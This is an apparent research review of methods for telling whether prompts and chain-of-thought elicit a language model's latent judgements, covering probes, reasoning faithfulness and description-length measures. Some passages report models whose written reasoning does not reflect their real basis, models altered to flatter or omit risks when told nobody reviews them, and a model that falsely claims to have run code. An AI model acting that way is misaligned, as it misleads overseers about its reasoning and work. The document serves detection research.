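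One Chinese construction shows the difference between a rule that a model can find by reasoning and one that it needs to be told. In questions that offer a choice, the word *haishi* can't occur together with the question particle *ma*. GPT-3.5 usually preferred the wrong sentence, picking the correct one only 18.7% of the time, and 16.7% with CoT. When given an explanation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 100%. Sonnet went from 60% to 100% with CoT, without any explanation. CoT seems to have brought out something Sonnet had already learned, whereas GPT-3.5 kept its wrong preference under CoT and reversed it when given the explanation.

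Scheinberg and colleagues describe their method as unlocking latent knowledge. This description fits best when a model benefits from an explanation it wrote itself, as Sonnet did (79.8% to 90.3% in English). But the request for each explanation included sample pairs labelled good and bad, so the explanation could also pass on information about the answer key. Scheinberg and colleagues didn't measure sentence probabilities, which the companies behind most closed models don't make available, so it is unclear whether the explanations mainly corrected answers on pairs where the model's probabilities already favoured the right sentence.

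### Is sentence probability a fair standard?

Sentence probability depends on length as well as grammar. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer sentences tend to score lower. This puts the grammatical sentence at a disadvantage when it is longer, as in Hardt's pairs, where the ungrammatical version lacks a verb.

Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens to correct for length lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the English pairs from 79.6% to 77.1%. A milder correction, which divides by ((5 + n)/6)^0.8, where n is the number of tokens, gave 79.2%. When Ide and colleagues applied the milder correction to the template method, it reversed the length bias, so the model did worse when the ungrammatical sentence was longer. Accuracy with the yes/no comparison was almost unrelated to length.

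Rare words also lower a sentence's probability. If "interview" is more common than "arrow" in the training text, its frequency works against the sensible sentence about the archer. A measure called SLOR corrects for both frequency and length:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − Σᵢ log u(tᵢ)] / n

Here u(tᵢ) is how often the token occurs overall. Calculating it requires the model's training data, which developers often keep private, so Ide and colleagues left SLOR out. Minimal pairs reduce the effect of word frequency because the two sentences share most of their words, but the effect remains when the words that differ have very different frequencies.

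Even perfectly corrected probabilities would be an imperfect measure of grammaticality, because a model learns to predict what people write, and people write ungrammatical sentences. Lampinen searched Chinchilla's training text for deeply nested sentences and examined 50 of the matches. Of the 43 that were actually nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors. A model can therefore give an ungrammatical sentence a high probability because it predicts such text well. Instruction tuning also changes the probabilities, and it lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 2.5 points, so even the unprompted preference depends on which version of the model a researcher tests.

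If a prompted answer disagrees with the model's sentence probabilities, that doesn't show which is wrong. Agreement on carefully matched sentence pairs is more informative, because sentence length and word frequency can't easily produce it.

Most other judgement tasks don't have an equally good unprompted measure. In the bakery example, comparing the probabilities of "Nobody could buy bread on Mill Street" and "People could still buy bread on Mill Street" after the sentence about the closed bakery would only measure which sentence a writer is more likely to put next. Writers often leave out what readers can work out for themselves, so a conclusion could be an improbable next sentence because it is so obvious.

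## Is the verdict already inside the model before it reasons?

On easy factual questions, a reasoning model often has its final answer before it writes any reasoning, and researchers can predict that answer from its activations at that point. On harder questions, the answer becomes predictable only as the model reasons. An early answer may be only a leaning towards yes or no, so it doesn't prove that the model has judged the item.

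### How to train a probe

Sentence probabilities can't show whether a model accepts the bakery inference, but its internal activations might. While a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled questions and records these numbers from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the question. The researcher then fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the numbers. The simplest version is

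p(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The researcher tests the probe on new questions and usually repeats the procedure for every layer.

The labels used to train a probe determine whether it looks for information about what is true or for a sign of what the model will say. The first kind of probe is trained on the correct answers, and the second on the answers the model went on to give. These two sets of labels are nearly the same for a model that is usually right. A probe trained on such a model could therefore have found either, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023).

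A researcher could test the bakery item by training a probe on other inferences and applying it to the bakery question with no demonstrations in the prompt. If the probe gave yes while the model answered no, that would be some evidence of a latent judgement that the bare question did not elicit.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

A probe may learn to do the task itself. Like a few-shot prompt, it needs labelled examples, and it usually gets thousands. If the activations contain the information needed for a judgement, the probe can combine it into a verdict that the model never forms. For instance, the activations probably record which words the two bakery sentences share. A probe could learn from its labels that sentence pairs with shared words are usually labelled yes. If it then answered yes for the bakery pair, that would not be evidence of the model's own view of the inference.

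The labels also reflect the standard of whoever wrote the answer key, so that standard partly determines how the probe classifies a disputed item such as the bakery inference.

Even information the model computed itself may play no part in its answer. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* that a probe's accuracy shows what one can extract from the activations, but not necessarily how the model uses them to produce text.

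Researchers have several ways to check a probe:

- In a control task, they give the probe arbitrary labels, such as a random but fixed label for each word. A probe that learns these easily is powerful enough to have learned the real task too, so its success on the real task says little about the model.
- In a transfer test, they apply the probe to a kind of item that was absent from its training. A shortcut such as counting shared words is likely to fail on at least some new kinds of item.
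- In an intervention, they change the activations along the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the model probably doesn't use that direction.

Changing a model's answers by intervening on a direction does not show what that direction represents. The steering vector that Dong and colleagues added to their models changed many answers, but it mostly moved the criterion.

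### The search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses two versions of each question, one followed by "yes" (x⁺) and one by "no" (x⁻). Only one of them can be right, so the method looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to one. It does this by minimising

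[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The second term rules out a probe that always gives 0.5. Such a probe scores 0.25, whereas one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.01.

Truth meets these conditions, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one version of each question, such as whether a particular person would agree with it. The method also doesn't identify which end of the direction means true, so researchers use some labelled items to decide. Mallen and colleagues describe Roger's 2023 finding that some probes with random weights could score highly once he had set their direction this way. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the search itself found anything.

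Labelled probes have also had mixed results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) report in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that common probing methods failed to find a reliable truth direction that carried over to other data, and that in some settings they did worse than zero-shot prompts. They argue that a probe needs a third category for statements the model represents as neither true nor false. A two-way probe labels every statement true or false, even when the model has no verdict on it.

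### Models trained to answer wrongly

To find out whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model in which the two differ. Mallen and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a false rule when the name was Bob. One task was to determine whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Bob's rule depended only on whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "not" or "nobody", so the word "Nobody" alone would have decided Bob's answer to the bakery item.

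The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe that predicted the model's output should now have followed Bob's rule. In the middle layers, the probes usually continued to give the correct answer instead. The measure of success was the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) / (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor)

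The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them, or 75% when the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of the items and tested it on the hardest quarter. On the inference task, this harder test had a floor AUC of 0.65 and a ceiling of 0.97. The method that performed best on average recovered 86% of that gap, for an AUC of about 0.93.

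Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% on average in the same test. It recovered only 15% when it searched all the prompts at once, as its inventors intended, and on the inference task it did no better than the floor.

Bob's rule changed the models' answers, but information about the correct answers remained in their activations. A rule induced by demonstrations could work similarly, so a model might answer yes after two demonstrations while its internal judgement remained no. The comparison is limited because Bob's rule came from fine-tuning, whereas demonstrations don't change the weights. The fine-tuning also taught the models the correct answers on Alice's prompts, so it may have strengthened the information that the probes later found.

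### When does the final answer become predictable?

The quirky models answered without reasoning, whereas Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used 5,280 questions from a checked version of MMLU, most of which mainly require recall, and the 198 hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Every question had four options, and the prompts contained no demonstrations.

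They tried to predict each model's final answer, right or wrong, at successive points in its reasoning. They used three methods:

- A probe predicted the answer from the activations up to that point. It could learn which tokens to give the most weight.
- For a forced answer, they cut the reasoning off, made the model answer at once, and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- A text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option that the model seemed to have settled on, or "N/A".

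On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster or slower the monitor's accuracy rose than the other methods' accuracy. In the table, zero means the monitor and the other methods improved at the same rate, and a high value means the monitor found an answer in the text that the other methods could already largely predict.

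| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and about twofold for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided even though its answer can already be predicted with high confidence. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% throughout.

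The monitor was late partly because it was instructed to answer "N/A" when in doubt. But the early accuracy of the other two methods doesn't depend on the monitor. The researchers could also stop the reasoning early with little loss of accuracy. When they took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens.

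Testing a probe on random labels does little to show whether it reads out a model's answers or has learned to answer the questions itself. Averaged over all points in the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to new MMLU questions 88.0% of the time. A probe trained on random labels was right 28.2% of the time, about chance, and they conclude that their probe reads out existing information. But random labels contain nothing to learn, so a probe trained on them would score at chance even if the probe trained on real labels had learned the task itself.

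Transfer between benchmarks is better evidence. The probe trained on MMLU predicted 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA without further training, but only 50.7% of GPT-OSS's. Forced answers, which involve no training, also revealed the early answers on MMLU. A small classifier is unlikely to have learned the facts of 57 subjects from a few thousand examples, so the early information almost certainly comes from the model. Neither method alters the activations, so neither shows that this information causes the final answer.

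Whether a model has an answer to a question before it reasons can also depend on the model's size. With a DeepSeek-R1 model of 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. With the full model, it was accurate almost at once.

### Do changes of mind in the text match changes inside?

Reasoning sometimes clearly changes the verdict. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the option matching those rules rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning text mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

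Over many responses, the match between reconsiderations in the text and shifts in the model's belief is looser. Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred 0.020 times per step in these responses and 0.045 times per step in the others. The rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold difference doesn't support that claim.

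The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after the probe's prediction shifted, but this did not happen on GPQA, and the pattern changed when the researchers used other window sizes. So a "wait" in the text is only a weak sign that the verdict is changing at that moment.

### Agreement between the layers

Xie and colleagues looked for the verdict at successive layers instead of successive steps. A model's last layer converts its activations into probabilities for the next token. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer shows what the model would answer if it stopped there, and needs no trained probe. Internal consistency is the share of earlier layers whose answer matches the final one:

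IC = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_ℓ 1(ŷ_ℓ = ŷ_L), summed from ℓ = 1 to L − 1

L is the number of layers and ŷ_ℓ is the answer at layer ℓ. If the final answer is "True" and 24 of the 31 earlier layers also give "True", the internal consistency is 0.77.

Inner layers can have a response bias of their own. On a test of logical deduction, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore balanced each layer's predictions between the two answers before comparing them.

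They tested four models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families on four sets of true/false questions. Correct answers tended to have higher internal consistency than wrong ones. Weighting each vote by its internal consistency raised average CoT accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points over ordinary self-consistency. (The gain of 1.8 to 4.9 points that Xie and colleagues state matches a comparison with greedy decoding.)

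Demonstrations generally raised internal consistency, while CoT prompting lowered it. The increase doesn't show whether demonstrations elicit a verdict or teach a rule. The examples could help a verdict from the middle layers reach the output, or they could teach the model a new rule that more of its layers follow. Either might make more layers agree.

The deduction test gives clearer evidence about reasoning. Its questions use invented words, as in "Every jompus is not spicy", and take three deductions to answer. Linear probes for the correct answer became steadily more accurate with each written step. On such questions, the model seems to reach its verdict as it writes.

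### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also test the role of reasoning without looking inside the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second experiment, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

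In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and gave the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for five of the tests. The first two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

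| Test | Reasoning cut | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the answer was nearly always the same with or without the full reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have corrected some answers and made almost as many others wrong. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often reasoning changed the answer.

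On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. This fits the later finding that larger DeepSeek models more often have an answer before they start reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the same length, and accuracy didn't improve, so extra tokens alone didn't help this model. If reasoning helped by giving the model more computation, the written steps had to contain the intermediate results.

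These tests can't establish where a verdict came from. A model may have a firm verdict and still follow a mistake that someone inserts into its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's actual reasoning.

### Do strong first answers survive?

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how firmly a model favoured an answer before it reasoned. They took the probabilities of its direct answers, without reasoning or demonstrations, as a stand-in for its prior belief. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability and highest when all the answers are equally likely.

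In tests with Mistral-7B, strong first answers tended to stay the same after reasoning, whether they were right or wrong. The reasoning in these cases was also shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe.

Keeping a confident answer after reasoning doesn't by itself show bias, because the answer may be correct. In a better test, Mistral-7B was given reasoning from OLMo2-7B that supported a different answer. On a commonsense test, Mistral adopted that answer in 83% of cases when its own belief was weak, but in only 51% when it was strong. On questions about social situations, the figures were 70% and 38%. Because OLMo2 wrote the reasoning, Mistral's own preference must have affected how it used the text, not what the text said.

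This method treats the model's direct answer as its belief, so it can't detect a verdict that the model's state supports but the bare question doesn't bring out. For the bakery item, it would record a "no".

### Yes to both questions

Something that comes before the reasoning may also be a response bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 4,834 pairs of questions. Each pair asked for the same comparison in both directions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, so one answer had to be yes and the other no. The researchers told each model to think step by step and sampled ten answers to each question.

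One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 answers, and in the published example it reasoned correctly from their hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also said no in 126 of 200 answers, and in the published example it reasoned that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

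Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that whole type of question had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. The correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that leaning. The table shows the share of pairs that met all three conditions.

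| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
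| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

These models all date from 2024 and 2025. Those that think at length before answering mostly had low rates. The lowest rate is partly due to missing answers, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,024 thinking tokens failed to give a clear verdict at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, but the model sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no. Allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate for four of the five models tested, though GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%.

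Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the models were already biased towards yes or no on certain types of question and then wrote reasoning to fit. They tested this by training probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, recorded before any reasoning, to predict how often the model would say yes to each type of question. On types absent from the probes' training data, the best probe explained 67% of the variation in yes-rates. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from many layers and positions. They propose steering the model along the probe's direction to see whether the bias changes, but they didn't do so.

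Alternatively, the order of the names may affect which facts a model recalls. That could explain many of the pairs, since in about half of them the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but kept the same argument. It can't explain a further 18% or so, in which the model used the same facts and changed only the argument.

In the experiment where the worked examples always had the answer (A), the reasoning likewise supported an answer that came from a bias, which the prompt had supplied. Most of the models in this study saw no worked examples, so their bias must come from training and from the wording of the question. It existed before the reasoning, but it wasn't a judgement about rivers or films. Swapping the names would reveal the difference, because it should change a judgement about the two places from yes to no but leave a leaning towards no unchanged.

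### A verdict kept, overturned or formed

The verdict a model gives after reasoning may have been in the model beforehand, may have replaced an earlier verdict, or may have come from the reasoning. Each case should leave different traces.

| | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning | If the reasoning is cut early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Probe and forced answer favour the final verdict | Little change | The final verdict |
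| Overturned | Both favour the opposite verdict | A clear switch | The earlier verdict |
| Formed | Neither clearly favours a verdict | A gradual rise in confidence | Unstable answers |

The "New World Order" answer was kept, the Python answer was overturned, and many of DeepSeek-R1's GPQA answers seem to have formed during the reasoning. To apply the scheme to yes/no questions, a researcher must first subtract the model's general bias on that type of question. Otherwise, a bias towards yes would look like a verdict the model held before reasoning and then kept.

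A verdict supports the claim that reasoning revealed the model's existing judgement only if the model held that verdict before reasoning and kept it. If the model formed its verdict while reasoning, CoT prompting may have elicited an ability to reason, but there was no existing judgement to reveal. Cases where the model overturned its earlier verdict are harder to classify, because the model had a judgement but reasoning led it to a different one, which may or may not be better.

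In the bakery example, the model answers no to the bare question and yes after the demonstrations and the reasoning. That change alone can't show whether the model's verdict changed. If a probe already favoured yes on the bare question, the model already held that verdict and its direct answer failed to express it.

The demonstrations create a further problem because they come before the bakery question in the prompt and can affect the activations at the question before the model writes any reasoning. A probe run at that point may detect a rule that the model has just taken from the bicycle and lamp demonstrations. An early yes would then show only that the verdict came before the reasoning, and the verdict could still have come from the prompt. The probes that Xie and colleagues used on the deduction test have this limitation because their prompt contained four worked examples.

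The researcher therefore also has to run the same probe without the demonstrations. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives yes a probability of 0.75 on the bare bakery question and 0.80 after the demonstrations. Then the model favoured yes from the start, and the demonstrations mainly changed what it said. If the figures are 0.20 and 0.80, the demonstrations probably produced the yes. The probe's readings may also differ just because the text before the question has changed, so the researcher should check that the probe stays accurate in both settings on inferences with undisputed answers.

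Another result is also possible. The probe might give 0.20 both times while the model's answer changes from no to yes. The demonstrations would then have changed the answer but not the underlying judgement, much as Bob's name did in the quirky models.

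## Can the amount of information in the examples separate eliciting from teaching?

Measuring the information in the examples can help separate eliciting an ability from teaching it, but it helps much less with judgements. The usual argument is that a handful of examples holds too little information to teach a broad change, so the ability must already have been there. This works for arithmetic, but a new standard for saying yes takes far less information, so a few answered questions can supply one. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests with flipped labels, 32 examples were enough to reverse most of text-davinci-002's verdicts.

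### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from labelled examples during fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. An even guess costs one bit, and a label the model was certain of costs nothing. The procedure runs as follows:

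1. Record what the first label costs the model as it stands.
2. Train the model on that example.
3. Do the same for each remaining example and add up the costs.
4. Subtract what the final model would pay for the same number of new labels.

The result is the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test

Here yᵢ is the label of question xᵢ, pᵢ₋₁ is the model's probability after training on the first i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average code length in bits per new label. In the invented case below, L_test is 0.2 bits.

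| Example | Probability of the correct label | Cost | Cost above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Encoding the five labels takes 2.7 bits. Encoding five new ones with the final model would take 1.0 bit, so the model learned 1.7 bits from training that help with new questions.

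Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob one label at a time, and both train their copies on it before she sends the next. The length of her message is the total number of bits she uses to send the labels. Information in the questions doesn't count, because Bob already has them.

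EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the data, because the early labels take more bits to encode when a model learns slowly. One set of examples also gives only an estimate of EDL, and another set of the same size can give a different one.

### What the total can hide

A positive EDL shows that the model got better at predicting labels, whatever the reason. Suppose every item in the invented case is labelled yes. The model could produce the losses in the table by raising its probability of yes from 0.50 to 0.87 for every question. The 1.7 bits would then measure a response bias. On a balanced test, the same bias would give an average loss of about 1.57 bits per item, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who uses EDL on a judgement task should therefore balance the labels.

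Learning the answer format can also look like a gain in ability. Suppose a model tends to open with "It depends", so it gives "yes" and "no" a probability of only 0.1 each. Encoding either label then takes 3.3 bits. Once the model learns to answer in one word, each label might have a probability of 0.5 and take one bit, although the model is still guessing. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or normalising the outputs. Here, dividing P(yes) by P(yes) + P(no) gives 0.5 from the start, so the apparent gain disappears.

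Random labels should provide a baseline, because nothing in the questions predicts them and so there is no rule to learn. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is then zero for a model that starts out close to an even guess. But a model with a firm judgement of its own might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.87. Its loss on random labels would then average 1.57 bits per label, and it could reduce this to 1.0 by learning to ignore its own judgement. EDL would be positive even though the labels contained no rule. On a judgement task, then, a positive EDL with random labels could be a sign that the model already had a judgement before it saw the examples.

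These cases show that a measured gain may not be a gain in judgement. Two other cases are relevant to the claim that a few examples contain too little information to teach anything.

A single example can settle which of many rules applies. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives yes for a certain question. A yes then has a probability of 1/8, so it provides three bits of information and identifies the rule. A no is seven times as likely and provides only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. On average, a yes/no label cannot provide more than one bit of information about the rule. Donoway and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the average information from a label can exceed the uncertainty in the label, which contradicts a standard result in information theory. Their detailed derivation is more careful, and limits the contribution of a label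 with k equally likely values to log₂ k bits.

Two labels can therefore pick out one of about four equally likely rules, and eight labels one of 256. That is more than enough information to choose between a strict and an everyday meaning of "infer", though far too little to teach arithmetic from nothing. Donoway and colleagues count such a choice as elicitation, because the model already has the competence that the example selects. By that definition, the loose standard for the bakery inference was "elicited" even if the model would never have used it without the demonstrations.

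The other case is a rule that affects only rare items. If a rule lowers the loss by Δ bits on a share π of the items, the average loss falls by only π · Δ. Suppose the strict and everyday meanings give different answers for 5% of inferences, and learning from the examples lowers the model's loss by one bit on each of those. The average loss falls by 0.05 bits per item. A researcher might conclude that the examples had taught the model almost nothing, although it had changed its standard on every item where the two meanings disagree. Computing the test loss separately for the disputed items would reveal the change.

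### The shape of the learning curve

Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the number of examples grows, because a single total can mislead. If a model already has the ability, it learns what to do from the first examples and later ones add little, so EDL per example should fall from the start. If the model has to learn several new things before it can do the task, EDL per example should rise at first.

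They illustrate the second case with a task made up of K separate concepts, where each example shows one concept at random and knowing a concept saves Δ bits on the items that use it. EDL per example is then approximately

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With ten concepts and Δ = 1, this gives 0.15 bits per example after 4 examples, 0.30 after 18, and 0.19 after 50. The value peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept. Few-shot prompts often contain four to eight examples, too few to show both the rise and the fall. Learning the format can also make EDL per example fall early, even when the model is learning something new.

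Experiments support the predicted difference between the curves. *Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper that uses the same measure, is probably the companion study that Donoway and colleagues announce. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often produce a large share of its best performance. Reaching a comparable level by teaching the ability took orders of magnitude more information. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

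Donoway and colleagues preview results with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the most convincing experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained it on a related task. The earlier teaching lowered the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and turned a rising curve into a falling one. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew what knowledge was latent in the model, whereas in the other comparisons they had to infer it.

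These tasks mostly have settled answers, so doing better on them means getting closer to an answer key that hardly anyone disputes. If the task were a yes/no judgement with a disputed standard, a falling curve could mean either that the model had recovered its own verdict or that it had quickly identified which standard the labels followed.

### How few parameters are enough?

One can also limit how much a model can store by training only a few of its parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues did this with randomly chosen parameters in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

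For complex abilities, this is a strong version of the small-information argument. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a storage capacity of 3.95 bits per parameter in full fine-tuning. At that rate, which may not hold when only a few parameters change, 100 parameters could store about 400 bits. That is too few to encode the ability to solve reasoning problems. But picking one of 1,000 equally likely rules takes only about ten bits, so 400 bits could easily hold a new rule about when to say yes.

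Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a comparison. They wanted to find out whether a model has a behaviour that it shows only in unusual circumstances. They train the model on open examples of the behaviour but let only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters change, usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. They divide that score by the score after training with all the parameters:

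R = score with fraction p / score with all parameters

R is close to 1 if the limited training worked about as well as the full training. R means little by itself, so they compare it with R for another model that lacks the behaviour, or for another behaviour that the same model lacks.

They first built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which behaved badly in one way, such as using flattery or leaving out obvious risks, when told that nobody would review its responses. Each had a control that behaved well regardless. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the behaviour produced it about equally often in the altered models and their controls. But after training on 450 examples with 5% of the parameters, each altered model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did.

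The method works only when the number of parameters that can change is within a certain range. With too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, the control also learns the behaviour, so the difference between the models disappears.

It also worked on behaviours the researchers had not created. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. A large automated search had found prompts that produce these claims, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

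Gemma3-27b-it tends to write as if distressed after several turns of conversation. It needed fewer parameters to recover this behaviour than two similar models without it needed to learn it, and fewer than Gemma itself needed to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds. Kane and colleagues say that Gemma needed 15–25% of the parameters in the comparison with other models but 5% in the comparison with other behaviours, so the fraction depends on the experiment.

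If a model learns a behaviour easily from examples, that doesn't show it already had exactly that behaviour. In another test, the researchers took seven models that other people had trained to hide certain behaviours, and gave them examples of related behaviours. One model had learned to be sceptical of AI legislation, and its examples showed someone dismissing safety checks and arguing for the quick release of powerful models. The method still separated all seven from an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Detecting related behaviours helps someone searching for hidden problems, but it makes the method weaker evidence that a model already had a particular judgement. A model might learn a loose standard of inference quickly because it already had a similar one.

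Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method needs examples, so a researcher has to know what to look for. They tested it on behaviours, not yes/no judgements. One could adapt it to judgements by training separate copies of a model on strict and everyday answers to the same inferences and comparing how many parameters each needs, but their experiments don't show whether this would work.

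### Abilities that prompts fail to bring out

A model may have an ability that a few examples fail to bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle. With ordinary prompts, some models succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal representation of colour or size, or exaggerated the colour in the input, all the models succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

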